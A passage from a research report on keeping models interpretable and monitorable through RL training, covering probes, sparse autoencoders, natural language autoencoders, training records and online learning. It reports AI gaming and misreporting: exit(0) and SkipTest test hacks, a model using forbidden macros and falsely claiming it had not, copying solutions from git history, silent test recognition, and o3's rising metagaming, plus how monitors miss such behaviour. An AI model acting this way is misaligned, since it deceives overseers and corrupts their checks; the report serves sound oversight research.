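2. Insert them into the prompt of a second model, the verbaliser, in place of one token, and let it write a description.
3. Give only the description to a third model, the reconstructor, which tries to rebuild h.
4. Train the reconstructor to reduce its error, and train the verbaliser by RL with

reward = −‖h − rebuilt h‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activations and 1 for perfect reconstruction. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

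The verbaliser is also trained with RL, and its reward, like an outcome-based reward, doesn't require readable text. To keep the descriptions readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on ordinary summaries and then used a KL penalty. The writing still got worse as training went on. But paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced accuracy only slightly, so most of the information was in their plain meaning.

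### When a concept's direction rotates

Suppose a model marks "this looks like a test" by adding 4 units to its activations along a certain direction. A researcher fits a probe whose w has length 1 and points the same way, so a test raises the score by 4. After another month of RL, the model still adds 4 units, but the direction has rotated by an angle θ while w has stayed where it was. A test now raises the score by

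4 × cos θ

The old probe picks up 3.46 of the 4 units at 30 degrees, 2 at 60 degrees, and 0 at 90 degrees. If the researcher set the alarm threshold at 3, the probe still works at 30 degrees but misses the test at 60. A new probe would recover all 4 units, so the model is as easy to read as before, even though the old probe no longer works.

Researchers usually score probes by AUC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. A useless probe gets 0.5. If the scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and their means are two standard deviations apart, the AUC is about 0.92. Halving that distance lowers the AUC only to 0.76, so a probe can lose half the separation between the classes and still score well above chance.

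### Old probes on new checkpoints

Tsatsos fitted probes to four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by SFT on 800,000 examples curated with R1. In the reasoning models, the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees, but the AUC changed by no more than 0.011. The old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation between the classes, compared with the 82% to 86% that the cosine rule predicts. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

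The alarm threshold held up less well than the ranking, so a developer who checked only the AUC would have missed the problem. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the probes' false alarm rate was 29% to 42% in the base models and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found much more damage. It covered two chat models, four kinds of probe and 12 kinds of update, for 2,520 cases in all. Fine-tuning with small add-on adapters lowered AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases. Storing the weights less precisely, which companies do to save money, caused such a drop in only 1% to 3%.

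Much of the disagreement may come from which concepts were tested. Across all the updates, probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of cases, but probes for requests that a model should refuse did in only 8%. Duan built the refusal probes from the same set of prompts that Tsatsos used. So Tsatsos may have tested a concept whose probes last relatively well, and a developer can't assume that a probe for deception or reward hacking would last as well.

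Duan trained new probes on the updated models, and these probes recovered most of the lost performance. The information had mostly survived, but the old probes were reading from the wrong place.

A probe can also be repaired without labels. The researcher runs the same ordinary text through both checkpoints, fits a formula that converts the new activations into the old ones, and applies the old probe to the converted activations. Realignment of this kind repaired all 111 failed probes on which Duan tried it. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, used it on small models that were still training. Probes on these models had fallen almost to chance within 1,500 steps, and realignment restored their full performance in all nine cases. Undoing a rotation recovered only about half the loss. Recovering the rest required stretching some directions and shrinking others, which the 60-degree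 example leaves out.

Realignment requires the old checkpoint, or at least its activations on a known set of texts. Ordinary text contains few examples of behaviour that arises only in rollouts, so a formula fitted to ordinary text could badly convert the activations produced during that behaviour without anyone noticing.

None of these results comes from a long RL run on a reasoning model. Tsatsos looked at some public RL checkpoints but dropped them because they had hardly changed. The cosine between their activations and the base model's was at least 0.9998, which is an angle of at most about 1 degree. This is encouraging for monitoring short runs, but it doesn't show what happens over a month, when many more weights have changed.

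### Keeping chosen facts readable

Dingeto mainly proposes making the model itself easier to read. During training, small linear predictors predict chosen facts about the text from the activations, such as whether a certain word has appeared, and their error is added to the model's loss. In Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million weights, newly fitted probes then recovered 64 chosen words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without this training. Any worsening in text prediction was too small to distinguish from zero.

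The benefit faded within a few hundred steps once the predictors were removed, and it didn't extend to words outside the chosen set. A developer would have to decide in advance what to keep readable and accept the overhead throughout the run. These predictors learn from facts that anyone can check in the text. By contrast, a probe used as a training signal may become unreliable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that a fixed probe used this way no longer flagged harmful answers.

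### Old dictionaries on new checkpoints

SAEs often still work after a model is fine-tuned. In tests on Mistral-7B by Kissane and colleagues, cited by Tsatsos, an SAE trained on the base model preserved 98.85% of the chat model's ability to predict text, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model. On the first Gemma 2B, however, the base model's SAE worked poorly. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports that SAEs transferred to the instruction-tuned version of another kind of language model at every layer tested except the deepest.

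Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence for RL in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a single SAE on pooled activations from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and its checkpoints from a GRPO run on mathematics, then used it to compare 13 checkpoints. The reconstruction error rose only from 0.521 to 0.539. The overlap between the features active in the base model and those active at the end fell to 0.716, where 1 would mean no change. As with the crosscoder results, RL changed the dictionary's coverage of the activations less than it changed when each feature fires.

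The SAE had already learned from the late checkpoints, so this isn't a real test of ageing. It does help show whether the most important features keep changing throughout RL, which Shi and colleagues' separate crosscoders left open. With one shared dictionary, Du and colleagues saw smooth change concentrated in about ten features, with about 86% of the total strengthening in the first 50 steps. This makes constant turnover seem less likely, at least in a small model at one layer.

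The strengthened features mostly concerned layout, such as arithmetic signs and the start of a new step. Adding their directions to the base model's activations raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly marked from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as RL's 17.5%. Adding random directions didn't have the same effect. But the share of correct answers regardless of format rose only modestly, so the features explain more about how this model learned to present its answers than about how it reasons. When the researchers trained for 2,000 more steps, the share of correct answers regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so an inspector who had studied only the early change would have learned mainly about formatting.

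### Old verbalisers, and the price of new ones

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether NLAs still work after fine-tuning. The researchers used four open models and fine-tuned 20 copies of each to hint at a secret word without revealing it. With Qwen2.5-7B, the NLA trained on the original model reconstructed the copies' activations slightly better than the original's. With Llama-3.3-70B, the fraction of variance explained fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the secret word. An NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was unusable on a coding version of the model trained on 5.5 trillion more tokens.

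The damage to the Llama NLA was three to five times as large on prompts about the secret word as on neutral ones. A developer who checks an old tool only on everyday text could therefore conclude that it still works, even though it fails on the behaviour that training changed.

If the labelled examples still apply, refitting a probe takes only a few hundred of them and a short calculation. Training a verbaliser takes far more compute. For an 8-billion-weight model, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used 500 rounds of RL with a batch size of 256, on top of the initial fine-tuning. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that training a new verbaliser for every fine-tuned copy would take more resources than the audit itself. Large dictionaries can also require a lot of compute. Barez and colleagues give a figure of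 about 3,844 GPU-hours, or 160 days on one GPU, for a set of cross-layer transcoders (relatives of the SAE that cover every layer) on a model with 9 billion weights. A developer could do this at a few milestones in a run, but not at every checkpoint.

### Audits with a planted aim

Researchers can test whether such tools help by hiding an aim in a model and asking others to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the known biases of reward models, then gave it to four teams who knew nothing about the aim. Three teams found it, using SAEs, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, didn't. Access to the internals and the data clearly helped, but the successful teams had both, so the result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

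Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate an intentionally misaligned model from the same work. Agents with an NLA were better at finding the root cause of its behaviour than agents with other tools, and they could find it without seeing the training data responsible. This is stronger evidence for reading activations, because the agents couldn't look up the answer in the training files.

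Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared several tools on three copies of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had trained to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice on extreme sports. The tools read the difference between each copy's activations and the original model's on neutral prompts. An AI agent then tried to infer what each copy had learned and received a grade from 1 to 5.

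| Evidence available to the agent | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens, which combines several simpler ways of reading the difference | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.67 |
| No internal access, but up to five prompts to each model | 1.80 |

The NLA did worse partly because its descriptions kept starting with remarks on genre and format, which the agent mistook for the main finding. The agent without internal access had only five prompts and might have done better with more.

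In the secret-word models, the most informative activations came before the user's message began. Researchers could sometimes read the word from them before the model wrote anything, which is useful when a model has learned to write little. But training on one theme probably leaves a stronger and simpler trace than a long RL run with thousands of kinds of tasks.

### Use before release

Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early checkpoints of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned that language long before the model switched to it, and they read as if the user were secretly a native speaker. This led the researchers to look for training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they found some.

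In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 in advance, and a separate method based on SAE features confirmed this.

The NLAs also picked up signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning it. In a scenario that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model never mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test, but the NLA descriptions referred to the scenario as constructed. Nobody can check directly what the model had concluded, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test scenarios more realistic. The signs became less common, as expected if the NLAs were detecting real recognition of tests. The method flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing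 evaluations.

The example most relevant to RL comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The task forbade macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but the model used one anyway and added a line to its code claiming that it hadn't. Its written reasoning didn't discuss this, but the NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, a sign of reward hacking that a developer reading only the chain of thought would have missed.

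### Descriptions with false details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat such descriptions as leads to check by other means, because NLAs make a substantial number of false claims. A description of a text on Korean history may get the dynasty right but name a source the text never mentions. Claims are more reliable when they concern broad themes rather than details, or when they recur over several tokens.

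Dingeto tested the details in a public NLA's descriptions by changing one claim at a time. If the reconstructor relied on a claim, changing it should have made the reconstruction worse, but this happened for only about 2% of the specific claims. The test misses many claims that matter, so the true figure is higher, but a good reconstruction score is not evidence for every sentence in a description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites a related system whose descriptions picked out the right activations from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple probes were still better at classifying the same activations, so a description can identify an activation without being informative about it.

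*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* offers evidence on the other side. It gave Qwen3-8B either a text or an NLA's descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations on that text, then asked about things the text didn't state, such as the native language of someone writing in English. The model did better with the descriptions for almost every wording of the question. The descriptions can evidently reveal information that the model holds but doesn't report when asked directly.

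### How readable is a single neuron?

In October 2026, the interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata challenged the assumption behind dictionaries and verbalisers that individual neurons are hard to interpret. He argued that most neurons track one main concept, with evidence from Qwen3-32B, an open model. If he is right, following a model through training becomes much easier. Neuron 500 in one checkpoint is neuron 500 in the next, so a developer could run the same text through both and see whether the neuron still responds to the same things, without fitting a dictionary. Qwen3-32B had already been through RL, so the finding would also count against the idea that RL necessarily makes a network unreadable.

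A neuron with one main concept can still respond to others. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 tokens, of which 700 are about legal contracts and 300 are about a mixture of other things. "Legal contracts" is a fair label, but someone who relies on it will be wrong 30% of the time. A rare concept, such as a grader's blind spot, is more likely to be among the 300. A single concept can also be spread over many neurons. If a model represents a plan to cheat across 200 neurons, each with a different main concept, reading the labels one by one won't reveal the plan.

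Labels of this kind also need causal checks. Barez and colleagues recommend three for SAE features, and they suit neurons equally well: whether switching the feature off removes the concept from the model's behaviour, whether switching it on produces the concept, and whether the feature affects anything else. A result from one finished model can't show the effect of RL. That would require measuring the share of neurons with a clear main concept before and after the same RL run.

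SAEs also have faults. Barez and colleagues report that 10% to 50% of the features in a poorly tuned dictionary may never or almost never activate. Other features fail on particular examples. A feature for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word has taken over part of its direction. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several, sometimes usefully, as when a feature for "bank" splits into one for rivers and one for finance. As with the directions A, B and C above, several combinations of features can explain the same activations, and training isn't guaranteed to find the one the network uses.

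The fault that matters most here is instability. If researchers train two SAEs on the same activations from different random starts, often fewer than half of the features match. Suppose a developer fits one SAE before a month of RL and another after it, and finds that 55% of the features are different. The model may have changed a great deal or not at all. To tell, the developer would need to fit a second SAE to the earlier checkpoint, measure how much the two SAEs for that checkpoint differ, and count only the differences beyond that amount.

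## Recording the training run

A developer can fit a second SAE to an earlier checkpoint only if that checkpoint still exists. Tracing a bad habit to its source likewise requires records of the attempts from which the model learned it, so developers have to decide during the run what to save.

### What to keep

| Part of the record | Contents | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | The weights at many steps, plus everything needed to resume training at a few of them | What was the model like at this point? |
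| Rollouts | Every token and action, the environment's responses, and the version of the weights that produced them | What did the model try? |
| Rewards | Each score, the grader's version and the exact text the grader received | What did training encourage? |
| Environment and code | The version of every task, test and training program | Which loopholes were open at the time? |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, length limits, random seeds and the probability of each token | How typical was this attempt? |
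| Human interventions | Bug fixes, restarts and changes to data or settings, with dates and reasons | Did the model change, or did someone change the task? |

The version of the weights matters because large RL systems generate rollouts and update weights on different machines. As Miahi and Belilovsky explain, a rollout used at one training step may come from weights several steps older. Someone who ran that rollout through the current checkpoint would be studying the activations of a different version of the model from the one that generated it.

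The grader's version is worth recording for a similar reason. If a company replaces its grader at step 600, average reward may jump at that step even though the model hasn't changed. The exact text given to graders is also worth keeping, because anyone who scans past runs for accidentally graded reasoning, as OpenAI did, needs to know what that text included.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) reports two problems with its training records. The logs held only hashes of the rollouts, short codes that can confirm a text is unchanged but can't reproduce it. Nautiyal therefore had to analyse fresh samples from a saved checkpoint instead of the original rollouts. One run had also silently resumed from an interrupted attempt, so its files mixed two runs. Checking that the run had started fresh and that its rollout count was complete caught this, but checking only that the model had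 trained would not have.

### What a complete record costs

Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 billion weights for 1,000 steps, using 1,024 rollouts of 8,000 tokens at each step. A 16-bit weight takes up 2 bytes, so one checkpoint is 14 GB. A token fits in 4 bytes, so one step's rollouts take 1,024 × 8,000 × 4 bytes, or about 33 MB.

| Saved at every step | One step | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
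| Rollouts | 33 MB | 33 GB |
| Rollouts with the probability of each token | 66 MB | 66 GB |
| Only the 16-bit weights that changed | 140 MB | 140 GB |
| All 16-bit weights | 14 GB | 14 TB |
| Everything needed to resume training | about 57 GB | about 57 TB |
| One layer's activations on the rollouts | about 66 GB | about 66 TB |

The third row uses Miahi and Belilovsky's measurement for a 7-billion-weight model. So few 16-bit values change at each step that a small patch is enough to reconstruct the new weights exactly.

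The fifth row is an estimate. To resume training, a developer also needs the 32-bit weights and the optimiser state, which includes running averages of past gradients. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports 923 GB for a checkpoint of this kind and about 225 GB for the same model's 16-bit weights, and the table applies that ratio. Saving a checkpoint in that system also held up training, originally for 307 seconds and then for 102 seconds with a faster method.

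The last row assumes 4,000 activations per token at 2 bytes each. Saving the activations is of little use, because anyone with the weights and the rollouts can recompute them.

A developer should therefore keep every rollout, which takes about 1/400 of the storage needed to keep every full checkpoint. Saving a full set of 16-bit weights every 100 steps and a patch for every step adds only about 280 GB and lets the developer rebuild the model at any step. Checkpoints for resuming training can be saved much less often.

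Some RL systems already produce the patches, because they have to send new weights to the machines that generate rollouts. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a system that writes each new policy to disk as a numbered version containing only the changed bytes. The system stops an update if a checksum fails or the patch belongs to a different base. These checks matter because each patch builds on the last, so a single error persists in every later version (*NeMo-DCR*, 2026). Saving full checkpoints regularly limits how many versions an error can affect.

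Rollouts become even smaller relative to saved weights as models grow, because the same text takes up the same space whatever the size of the model that wrote it. *NeMo-DCR* mentions a 1,024 GiB checkpoint whose patches averaged 1.98% of its size, or about 20 GiB per step. Agents' rollouts can be much larger, though, if the record includes the files and tool outputs the agents worked with.

### Reward hacks in a frontier run

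*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers had a language model read rollouts while a frontier model was still training. In coding tasks where it had to make a set of tests pass, the frontier model found two general ways to cheat. It could call `exit(0)`, which ended the program before all the tests had run, or raise a `SkipTest` exception, which made the testing software skip them. Both hacks spread to nearly every training environment.

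The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model with a simple prompt. The researchers measured how much it caught by searching the rollouts for the text patterns that the two hacks left. They compared a monitor given the full rollouts with one given only the actions and final outputs.

| Measure | With the reasoning text | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exit hacks caught | 93% | 40% |
| SkipTest hacks caught | 97% | 80% |
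| Both hacks together | 95% | 60% |
| Alarms that matched one of the two hacks | 77% | 81% |

In 1,000 hacked rollouts, the first monitor would miss about 50 and the second about 400. The last row understates both monitors' accuracy because it counts alarms about any other kind of cheating as false. The monitor did find other kinds, such as writing programs that read the expected answers from the test files and decompiling leftover files that contained the solution.

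People would have found the two widespread hacks without the monitor. Staff noticed the exit hack at the same time as the monitor flagged it, and Baker and colleagues think they would have found SkipTest soon after the monitor did. Automated reading is probably more valuable for hacks that work on only a few problems, but nobody knows how many of those the monitor missed.

Reading the reasoning may also be less of an advantage with newer models. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that the 2025 model often stated its plans with phrases like "Let's hack", whereas GPT-6 Astra tends to describe its workarounds as ordinary code.

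Both hacks declined sharply after staff patched the bugs that allowed them. Without a record of the patches, someone looking at the hacking rate later might conclude that the model had learned to stop cheating, when in fact the cheats no longer worked.

### Reasoning about graders in o3

Baker and colleagues told their monitor what kind of behaviour to look for. Saved checkpoints also let researchers find gradual changes that nobody was watching for during the run. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) compares how checkpoints reasoned on the same tests. The checkpoints came from part of the RL that made o3 more capable, before any safety training.

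They were interested in metagaming, which they define as reasoning about feedback or oversight that comes from outside the task's scenario. In one test, the model was told not to use code for its calculations, and it considered whether anyone would see the code it ran.

During RL, metagaming increased on both alignment and capability tests. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. The share of capability tests in which it wrote this stayed at zero.

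Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming. In a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning barely changed. The increase depended on incentives. In another test, the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, and checkpoints from later in RL more often mentioned being evaluated. When the researchers changed the story so that a low score would block deployment, these mentions did not increase.

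The reward log would not have shown any of this. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare over this stretch of training, and in one of the tests the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started.

The meaning of some words also changed. The model increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be monitoring or scoring it, even when nothing in the story matched these words. A keyword list from an early checkpoint would have missed this, which is a case of expiry. The text also became somewhat less legible, though still readable. The researchers worked out the new meanings, but they needed extensive manual review to spot them.

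The results for the released o3, which had also been through safety training, are harder to interpret. On the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On the test about blocking deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%.

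### Searching a million transcripts

The 1,000-step run in the cost example produces about a million rollouts, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training produced 5.3 million. Nobody could read that many, so developers need software to choose what people read.

Most tools start from a description of the behaviour to look for. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* presents an open-source program that runs "scanners" over thousands of transcripts at once to find behaviour such as refusals, failed commands or signs that a model recognised a test. AISI advises researchers to read some transcripts themselves before designing a scanner, then check its results against human judgements. Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, helps users turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into detailed criteria that a language model can apply. Users can also ask its agent open questions,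 such as why their model keeps failing.

A language model may miss a problem that nobody has described to it. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge a transcript in which an agent ran "git log" to look through a project's history, which on that benchmark contained the correct solution. Claude classified the command as a routine step, and identified the problem only after reading a report about the exploit.

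Hodoscope looks for differences between groups of transcripts instead:

1. Split each transcript into single actions, and have a language model summarise each action without the details of the task.
2. Convert the summaries into lists of numbers and place them on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.
3. At each point on the map, calculate

difference = density of one group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

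4. Have a person read examples from the areas where the difference is largest.

The groups can be different models on one benchmark or one model under different conditions. Comparing models on Commit0, a coding benchmark, revealed a cluster of commands that searched the project history. Some models had been copying the original code from that history. After the benchmark's maintainers removed it, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

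On three benchmarks, a reviewer who followed Hodoscope's order would reach the first confirmed exploit after about 1, 3 and 4 actions, compared with 6, 29 and 91 in random order. Without the comparison between groups, the figures were 1, 4 and 62, so the comparison made a large difference on only one benchmark.

A developer could apply this method to an RL run by comparing early rollouts with late ones. A hack that became common during training should stand out, but one that was just as common at the start would not.

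In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied changes during RL using 6,400 rollouts from two runs in which a model with 235 billion weights learned to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. They fed the transcripts to a second model, for which a sparse autoencoder already existed, and looked for features that became stronger or weaker over the run. The second model never changed, so its autoencoder couldn't go out of date as the first trained, but this method could only detect changes that appeared in the text.

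One of the two runs failed to improve. The rewards in the two runs were similar until batch 9, but from batch 6 a classifier using 20 features could distinguish their transcripts. Most of the signal came from one feature, which tracked whether the model had learned to end a phase of the game correctly. The result is encouraging, but two runs are too few to test this method as a warning system.

The study also shows that plausible summaries can be unreliable. Language models read condensed versions of the transcripts and proposed 14 descriptions of how play had changed. Experts rated these highly, but only 3 of them helped other language models tell early samples from late ones. Of 29 groups of related SAE features, 26 passed the same test. When people tried the task, some SAE descriptions raised their accuracy by up to 52 percentage points, but another lowered it by 28.

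Small samples can also miss rare reward hacks. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) concludes that RL taught a coding agent to explore more, not to exploit its rewards. Part of the evidence came from a language model that compared 30 pairs of transcripts from before and after RL. If 1% of the later transcripts contained a hack, a sample of 30 would have about a 74% chance of including none. The study also used statistics from about 11,000 training rollouts, but counts of tool calls and reasoning tokens can't rule out a rare hack either.

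### Tracing a behaviour to its rollouts

Finding a bad habit in the transcripts doesn't show which rollouts taught it. Training-data attribution tries to work this out from gradients. One widely used method, TracIn, relies on a simple approximation that Barez and colleagues derive for ordinary training. An update on example z moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on z. If the same direction also lowers the loss on behaviour b, the update made b more likely. Adding up the effects gives

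influence of z on b = sum over updates that used z of learning rate × (gradient of loss on b · gradient of loss on z)

where the loss on b is −log P(b), and the dot works as in a linear probe.

Suppose a network has two weights, the learning rate is 0.01 and the gradient for the behaviour is (2, −1). A rollout with gradient (3, 1) scores 0.01 × (6 − 1) = 0.05, so training on it lowered the loss on the behaviour by about 0.05, which made the behaviour more likely. A rollout with gradient (−1, 2) scores −0.04, so training on it made the behaviour less likely. In practice, researchers compute the gradients only at saved checkpoints, so the method needs both those saved weights and the text of the rollouts.

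RL violates this sum's assumption that the training data would have been the same whatever the model had learned. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 happens to exit early and pass the tests. The reward makes early exits slightly more common, so the next batch contains more of them, and training on those reinforces the behavior further. TracIn credits the first attempt only with the effect of its own update, even if that update led to all the later early exits.

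*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the first study of attribution for this kind of RL, avoided the problem by analysing one round at a time, since the rollouts within a round are already fixed. The study found that the most harmful records tended to have misleading advantage estimates. For example, the algorithm might have scored a bad move as better than average. Removing harmful records made training faster. But this method can't trace a habit from one round to the next.

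Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, tried to measure influence over several rounds. They define it as

influence of z = f(final policy without z) − f(final policy with z)

where f measures the behaviour of interest, and the policy without z also generates its own later rollouts. Retraining for every example would be far too expensive, so they estimate how a small change to the weights carries through later updates and how it alters later rollouts. In a simulated moon landing, some examples that looked harmful within one round turned out to be helpful over several.

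Their estimates were better than TracIn's but still weak. In two simulated robot tasks, they had rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.22 with the effects of actually removing data and retraining, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. Including the effect on later rollouts made almost no difference, but the test covered only two consecutive rounds, so this may not hold generally. The effect on later rollouts should matter for a rare hack that spreads because each round produces more of it. Liu and colleagues leave open when the effect becomes important.

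Nautiyal tested whether attribution can find the rollouts that caused a known habit in a language model with 1.5 billion weights. The model first learned from a few examples to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word. During the first 200 of 1,000 GRPO steps, a random half of the rollouts were eligible for a large bonus if they contained the second word. An attribution method should therefore identify the rollouts that earned the bonus.

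The methods found the training steps where learning took place, not the rollouts that taught the word. In three runs, between 38% and 42% of the rollouts that TracIn-style scores ranked highest had earned the bonus, compared with about 9% by chance. But ranking training steps by gradient size, without any information about the behaviour, did about as well. Steps with a bonus tended to have large gradients because the bonus created the unequal rewards that GRPO learns from.

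Scoring individual rollouts was no more reliable. After Nautiyal controlled for how predictable the text was, the AUC was 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs, where 0.5 is chance. With a new set of samples from the second run's checkpoint, the AUC for that run fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Gradients from only the planted word's tokens matched the behaviour in all three runs and may be a better starting point, but many bad habits, such as flattery, have no single word that identifies them.

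Retraining gave a much clearer result. In an earlier, similar experiment, Nautiyal removed the rollouts that had earned the bonus and retrained the model. It then used the planted word on 15 to 35 percentage points fewer test prompts, whereas removing the same number of other rollouts made no difference. This is strong evidence that the rollouts that earned the bonus caused the model to use the word more often, but each test requires another training run.

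### Runs that don't repeat

Retraining without some of the data is most informative when nothing else differs between the two runs. This is rare in RL, where runs usually differ even with the same code, data and random seed. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In the usual 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding 1 + 1 first gives 258.

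The order can depend on how busy a machine is. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that a model's output can vary with the number of requests a processor handles together. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that splitting a model across a different number of processors also changes the results. In RL, a tiny difference can change one token, which can then change the rest of the rollout, the reward and every later update.

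Engineers can remove these differences. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports an RL run on a model with 1.7 billion weights in which the software that generated rollouts and the software that trained on them calculated bit-for-bit identical probabilities. But the run used a single machine and alternated between generating and training, which vLLM acknowledges is uncommon at large scale.

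With the saved rollouts and rewards, a developer can repeat the updates without generating any text, so a small numerical difference can't lead to different rollouts. Repeating the updates retraces what happened, but it can't show what would have happened without a particular rollout, because the model would have learned something different and then written different rollouts.

To separate the rollout's effect from chance, a developer needs several new runs, both with and without it. Nautiyal's three runs used the same settings except for the random seed, yet the final models used the planted word on 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts. A developer who compared only one retrained model with one original could easily mistake this variation for the effect of removing the rollout.

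### What was rewarded and what was learned

A complete log contains every reward, but a model can learn a broader behaviour than the one that was rewarded. In the Diplomacy run, the model received 0.02 points for each message it sent during certain phases, and it learned to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate entries in its private diary, which had never been rewarded. Yan and colleagues noticed the diary entries only because they were reading transcripts by hand to investigate the messages.

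The reward log explains the duplicate messages but gives no reason to look at the diary. The diary was part of the game, so the evidence was in the rollouts. But if the same habit had also affected how the model writes emails or code, no log of Diplomacy games could have shown it. The developer would have had to test saved checkpoints on tasks outside the training run.

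## Systems that keep learning after release

If training ends before anyone uses a model, the developer has time to test the saved checkpoints. But some companies now train their models on live use, with users' reactions as the reward, and release each new checkpoint to those users within hours.

### Versions and live updates

Most language models keep the same weights between releases. Developers train and evaluate each version before release, and any user conversations they collect afterwards affect only later versions. When a model learns from live use, its weights keep changing while people rely on it.

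Even a versioned model can change without its users knowing. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine companies disclose about the models they sell access to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A company can also change the hidden instructions, the safety filters or how it routes requests between models, without updating the weights. Eight of the nine companies published release notes, but only two flagged safety-relevant changes in them.

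None of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering their requests was the one described in its safety evaluation. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed version that outsiders could call, but they still had to trust Anthropic that this version was the one running. Abraham and Bucknall looked only at public information, so the companies may keep much better records internally. Such a check is technically possible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash of its contents.

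### Learning from users' reactions

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, has trained at least two of them on live use. Tab suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and handled over 400 million requests a day according to Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Composer is an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described its training in March 2026. The loop works like this:

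1. Serve the current checkpoint to users.
2. Record how they react, for example whether they accept a suggestion or send an annoyed follow-up.
3. Convert the reactions into rewards.
4. Update the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely.
5. Test the new checkpoint and, if it hasn't become worse, serve it in place of the old one.

In Jain's simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

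0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of +0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. The model should therefore learn to make no suggestion when the chance is below 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Jain presumes that Tab represents the probability p internally, or at least whether p exceeds 25%, but nobody programmed it to do so, and any such representation would have to come from training. An inspector would have to find out whether it exists, and might have to check again after the next update.

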